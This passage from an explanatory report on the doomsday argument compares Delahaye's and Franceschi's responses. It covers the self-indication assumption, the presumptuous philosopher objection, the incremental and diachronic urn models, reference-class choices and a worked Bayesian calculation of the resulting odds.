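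He ends by asking whether readers are still so sure that the magnifying effect is the definitive solution to both puzzles. He doesn't answer, and by asking he retracts much of his earlier "définitivement".

Bostrom had made the same difficulty into an objection, the "presumptuous philosopher". He imagines physicists in 2100 who have two equally credible theories of the universe, one with a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely. Bostrom and Ćirković regard this as close to a refutation of the SIA.

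Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories were about equally likely beforehand, but adds that perhaps they shouldn't be. If a stranger promises to repay your dollar tomorrow with ten million, you keep the dollar, which suggests that you trust promises less the larger they are. Theories of enormous universes might deserve less trust in the same way. Bostrom and Ćirković reply that cosmologists show no such preference for small universes, and they change the example so that both universes are the same size but one is more densely populated. Delahaye's two theories are of this kind, so treating larger universes as less likely beforehand wouldn't help him. Treating theories with more observers as less likely would, but it would also cancel the SIA and bring the doomsday argument back.

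Rejecting the SIA has a similar drawback. *The unpresumptuous philosopher*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares thirders and halfers on a version of Sleeping Beauty with very many wakings after tails. With a million wakings, a thirder who wakes up is almost certain of tails, while a halfer who learns that it is the first day becomes almost certain of heads, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. The post concludes that both are equally presumptuous, so the objection can't favour one side. Leslie's 99.9% probability of an early end supports that conclusion, since he also reaches it without any new observation.

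Recent work has not removed the difficulty. The SIA favours a crowded universe, but we have found no sign of other civilisations, an absence known as the "Great Silence". *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes this as an apparent contradiction, even though searches have covered only a small volume, and suggests that supporters of the SIA need some mechanism that suppresses observers.

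*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) avoids the extraterrestrials by a different rule. It imagines Alice, who has spent her life in a cell and knows only that she exists. With a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude, weighting by her chances of existing would make her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. The paper finds this unacceptable and also treats Alice as a random pick from all the observers there are, which removes the effect. Her existence then counts only against theories on which there would probably be no observers at all, and Delahaye's two theories of life both stay at about 1/2. But under this rule a birth rank does more than exclude smaller totals. It also makes each larger total less probable in proportion to its size, and for Delahaye's two theories of humanity that puts the early end back at 99.9%. (The first section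 of this report wrongly attributes to the paper the view that a rank only excludes smaller totals. That is the view of Radford Neal, which the paper disputes.)

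## What is known of the 1996 manuscript, and how did Paul Franceschi approach the choice of model?

Bostrom credits the babies paradox to Delahaye's unpublished 1996 manuscript, which Franceschi also cites, but they report very little else of what is in it. Its title refers to a "search for models" for the argument of Carter and Leslie. Franceschi ends his 2009 article by remarking that the doomsday argument highlights how hard it is to apply probabilistic models to everyday situations, and adds in a note that Delahaye also stressed this in 1996. He doesn't say which models Delahaye examined or whether Delahaye preferred one.

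The two men knew of each other's work. Franceschi thanks Delahaye, along with Leslie, Sober and others, for comments on drafts of the 2009 article. Delahaye's July 2003 column in Pour la Science lists Franceschi's thesis, *Une Application Des N-Univers A L'argument De L'apocalypse* (2002), as further reading. The thesis dates from eight months earlier, deals with both Sleeping Beauty and the doomsday argument, and includes "baby paradox" among its keywords. None of this shows that either man took his solution from the other. Delahaye's column doesn't discuss Franceschi's ideas, and the notes to Franceschi's first article on the subject, in 1998, don't mention Delahaye.

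In his thesis, Franceschi treats the doomsday argument as one of a family of puzzles that compare a real situation to an urn. *A Brief Introduction to N-universes* describes his tool for such puzzles, the "n-universe", a simplified model that the reader builds step by step from the description of a thought experiment. For the doomsday argument, he must find the urn model that matches our situation. The two-urn model, in which drawing a low-numbered ball makes the urn with fewer balls more probable, is only one candidate.

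### The token dispenser and the incremental urn

William Eckhardt proposed a machine instead of an urn. It expels numbered tokens in order, one a minute, and stops after either 50 (early doom) or 100 (late doom). George Sowers described a similar procedure with a stopwatch and a marker. You draw unnumbered balls from an urn, one a minute, and number them in order. You stop after an arbitrary time, and the last ball is number 7.

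The ball's number is no evidence about the size of the urn. In a November 2002 draft of his article, Franceschi uses Bayes' rule to explain that the odds don't change because the evidence has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses. After seven minutes you would be holding ball 7 whichever urn you had chosen, as long as the smaller one hadn't run out. If human births are like this, a rank of 60 billion shows only that about 60 billion people have been born so far.

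Franceschi answers with the incremental urn. A coin toss puts 10 or 1,000 numbered balls in an urn, and a hidden device draws one of them at random. The device then ejects the balls in order, one a second, from number 1 up to the ball it drew. If it stops after ball 5, the small urn is 99% probable, as in the original model, because the hidden draw is the same. Yet each ball's number depends on when it came out, just as a birth rank depends on the time of birth. A number can therefore follow the order of time and still be the result of a random draw.

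The incremental urn doesn't show that our birth ranks were drawn at random. In the 2002 draft, Franceschi notes that an observer would see no difference between the incremental urn and Sowers's procedure. He asks whether God gathered the souls of all future humans before the first birth and drew lots for their ranks, and answers that we have no evidence of this. By 2009 he thought the incremental urn was enough to rule out the token dispenser as a candidate model. This goes too far, because the urn shows only that a rank fixed by time can be random. The dispenser could still be the right model for humanity.

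Bostrom replies to Sowers differently, without assuming a hidden draw. According to the summary in the *Preprint archive*, he holds that the doomsday argument presupposes random sampling only metaphorically. On this view, the lack of a mechanism for the draw is no objection, though one must still justify reasoning as if there had been one.

### The diachronic urn

Eckhardt also asked how the random selection of a rank could give the right weight to people who haven't been born yet. Franceschi considers this objection potentially stronger and bases another urn model on it. Ten balls go into the urn whichever way the coin lands. You draw one, and it is number 5. After the draw, another 990 balls go in, but only if the coin landed heads.

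The chance of drawing ball 5 was 1/10 in both cases, so the coin is still equally likely to have landed either way. Franceschi calls this urn "diachronic" because the balls may arrive at different times, and he calls the usual model "synchronic".

Leslie had mentioned a related difficulty in 1993, which is that the number of names in the argument's imaginary urn isn't yet settled if the world is indeterministic. Franceschi takes this as an admission that the diachronic urn could be the right model. But in his example, the priors don't shift because you couldn't have drawn any of the 990 later balls, not because of indeterminism. The coin has already landed when you draw, so the final total is settled even though you don't know it. The equivalent claim about humanity is that you couldn't have been one of the people who come after us. Leslie assumes the opposite when he counts them in the reference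 class, and the diachronic urn makes this disagreement precise without resolving it.

The 2002 draft describes a machine that either stops or continues at each step, and the size of its urn isn't settled until it tosses a coin partway through. Franceschi concluded that the shift towards the small urn survives, and offered this as a partial counterexample to Eckhardt. But the shift occurs only if the machine stops after the toss. Before the toss, the machine picks from the numbers up to 1,000 in every case, so an early stop is equally probable on both hypotheses. As with the diachronic urn, a draw that couldn't have picked the later balls is therefore no evidence about whether they will arrive.

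### Who counts as human?

Before choosing an urn, one has to decide what the balls stand for. Eckhardt asked whether we have better reason to think of ourselves as random humans than as random vertebrates or random social animals, noting that a random social animal is much more likely to be an insect than a human. Leslie replied that one can set the boundary more or less where one likes, even excluding future beings with an IQ above 5,000 as "demigods", provided one adjusts the prior to match.

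Franceschi based his 1998 solution on this freedom. As Franceschi (1999) summarises it in *The Doomsday Argument and Hempel's Problem*, we have no objective criterion for choosing between our subspecies *Homo sapiens sapiens*, the species *Homo sapiens*, the genus *Homo*, or a wider group that includes our distant descendants. The Bayesian shift occurs for each of these, and also for the class of humans who have never known the computer. That class will certainly die out before humanity as a whole, but this frightens nobody, because other people will take their place. Similarly, our subspecies could end soon while a wider class survives, as often happens in evolution. Franceschi therefore accepts Carter and Leslie's calculation for any given class but thinks the result is harmless.

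Franceschi finds the same arbitrariness in a puzzle by the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a grey umbrella seems to confirm that ravens are black. Franceschi argues that whether it does depends on whether we include umbrellas among the things we compare with ravens, and we don't have to. The problem disappears when the class is fixed in advance. If someone cuts a cubic metre of rock into 1,000 blocks, each of quartz or white feldspar, then finding a poor-quality block of quartz can properly support the hypothesis that all the feldspar is of gem quality. The contents of an urn of balls are also fixed in advance, but Franceschi thinks "humanity" is more like "everything that isn't a raven", because we have to choose what to include in it.

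Franceschi's approach resembles that of the letters Delahaye dismissed in 2003, whose writers thought the notion of a human being was too vague for a probability calculation. But Franceschi allows Leslie to do the calculation for every class, and then compares the results.

The comparison doesn't remove the threat, however. Leslie agreed that if all humans became enormously intelligent or acquired robot-like bodies, this would hardly be a "doomsday" of an interesting kind. He saw strong grounds for counting our much-altered descendants in the same class as us, as long as they remained well above the level of chimpanzees. If that wide class ends early, it has no successors, and his calculation applies to it fully. An answer to Leslie must explain why the shift might fail for the wide class, which the 1998 solution doesn't do.

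### Four cases with equal weights

The 2009 article tries to supply it by combining the wider class with the diachronic urn. Franceschi now uses red balls for *Homo sapiens sapiens* and green balls for a more advanced successor that he names *Homo sapiens supersapiens*. Together they make up the species *Homo sapiens*. Green balls can only arrive after the draw, so if any do, the diachronic urn applies to the species. For the red balls alone, either urn may be the right one.

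Franceschi sees no objective reason to prefer one urn to the other, because Leslie hasn't shown that all the balls are present at the draw and Eckhardt hasn't shown that they never are. He therefore applies a principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them, and assigns each urn a probability of 1/2. He then splits each half equally between a future with successors and one without.

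| Urn for our subspecies | Do successors appear? | Outcome, according to Franceschi | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronic | No | The whole species soon dies out: frightening | 1/4 |
| Synchronic | Yes | Our subspecies soon dies out, its successors live on: reassuring | 1/4 |
| Diachronic | No | Our subspecies survives: reassuring | 1/4 |
| Diachronic | Yes | Both survive: reassuring | 1/4 |

The frightening scenario has a total weight of 1/4 and the reassuring ones 3/4. Franceschi concludes that some risk remains but that we no longer have to give up our intuitions about the future.

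The equal weights are hard to justify. Franceschi (2014), in *Éléments d'un contextualisme dialectique*, defends a general principle of giving equal importance to both sides of an opposition, such as synchronic and diachronic. He compares this to the duty of a judge, who must consider the evidence for and against the accused, whereas a lawyer may present only one side. But a judge who considers both sides fairly doesn't have to conclude that guilt and innocence are equally probable. Similarly, our ignorance about whether a new subspecies will replace us is a poor reason to put the chance at exactly one half.

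Even if one accepts every weight, the 1/4 has a more basic problem, because the table treats each urn as if it determined how many balls there will be. But in the diachronic urn, the extra balls arrive only if the coin landed heads, so half the time our subspecies ends early there too. In the synchronic urn, a low draw makes a small total very probable but not certain.

The following calculation is not in Franceschi's article. Suppose that each urn has a probability of 1/2, that the coin is fair, and that you draw ball 5. If the final total is 10, this had a probability of 1/10 with either urn. If the total is 1,000, it had a probability of 1/1,000 with the synchronic urn and 1/10 with the diachronic one. The posterior probability of the small total is then

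$$\frac{1/2 \times 1/10}{1/2 \times 1/10 + 1/2 \times \left(1/2 \times 1/1000 + 1/2 \times 1/10\right)} = 0.664$$

The small total therefore ends up with a probability of about 66%. Franceschi's 1/4 comes from counting equally weighted scenarios and is not the probability of an early end given one's birth rank. If successors appear half the time regardless of what happens to us, the probability that our subspecies ends early without successors is about 33%.

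Still, the calculation weakens the argument, as Franceschi wanted, and by more than the 66% suggests. Drawing ball 5 favours the small total by a factor of just under 2, where the synchronic urn alone would give 100. The factor can't exceed 2 however large the later population might be, because half of the weight is on an urn in which ball 5 is equally likely under both totals. Someone who initially gave an early end a 1% chance would raise that to just under 2%, instead of the 50.25% that Leslie's reasoning gives.

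### Two ways to stop the shift

Delahaye changes the prior odds in Bayes' rule, while Franceschi changes the factor by which birth rank multiplies them. The odds below are for an early end against a late one, using the totals of 100 billion and 100,000 billion people that appear in both men's work.

| Reasoning | Odds before birth rank | Factor from birth rank | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | 1 to 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
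| Delahaye in 2003 | 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Diachronic urn | 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Both urns, equally weighted | 1 to 1 | about 2 | about 2 to 1 |

Delahaye keeps Leslie's factor of 1,000 but cancels it in advance with the magnifying effect. The diachronic urn does not change the priors, and it makes the rank equally probable on both theories. Since Franceschi still gives half the weight to Leslie's urn, he reduces the shift but does not remove it.

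Delahaye and Franceschi also disagree about Sleeping Beauty. Delahaye settled on 1/3. In a 2008 paper, whose abstract is in the *Preprint archive*, Franceschi divides a Monday waking into two situations with different probabilities. He applies the argument for 1/3 to one. For the other, his reasoning resembles the argument for 1/2 but leads to different conclusions.

The diachronic urn avoids the problem that extraterrestrials pose for Delahaye's remedy, but it works only when the extra people come later. If a coin toss decides whether ten people or 1,000 occupy numbered rooms, as in Olum's experiments, and everyone is there at once, the urn is synchronic. In that case, Franceschi has no objection to someone with a low room number shifting 100 to 1 towards the smaller group. Delahaye's extra step would cancel that shift, as it does for humanity, because the step depends on how many people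 there are, not on when they live.
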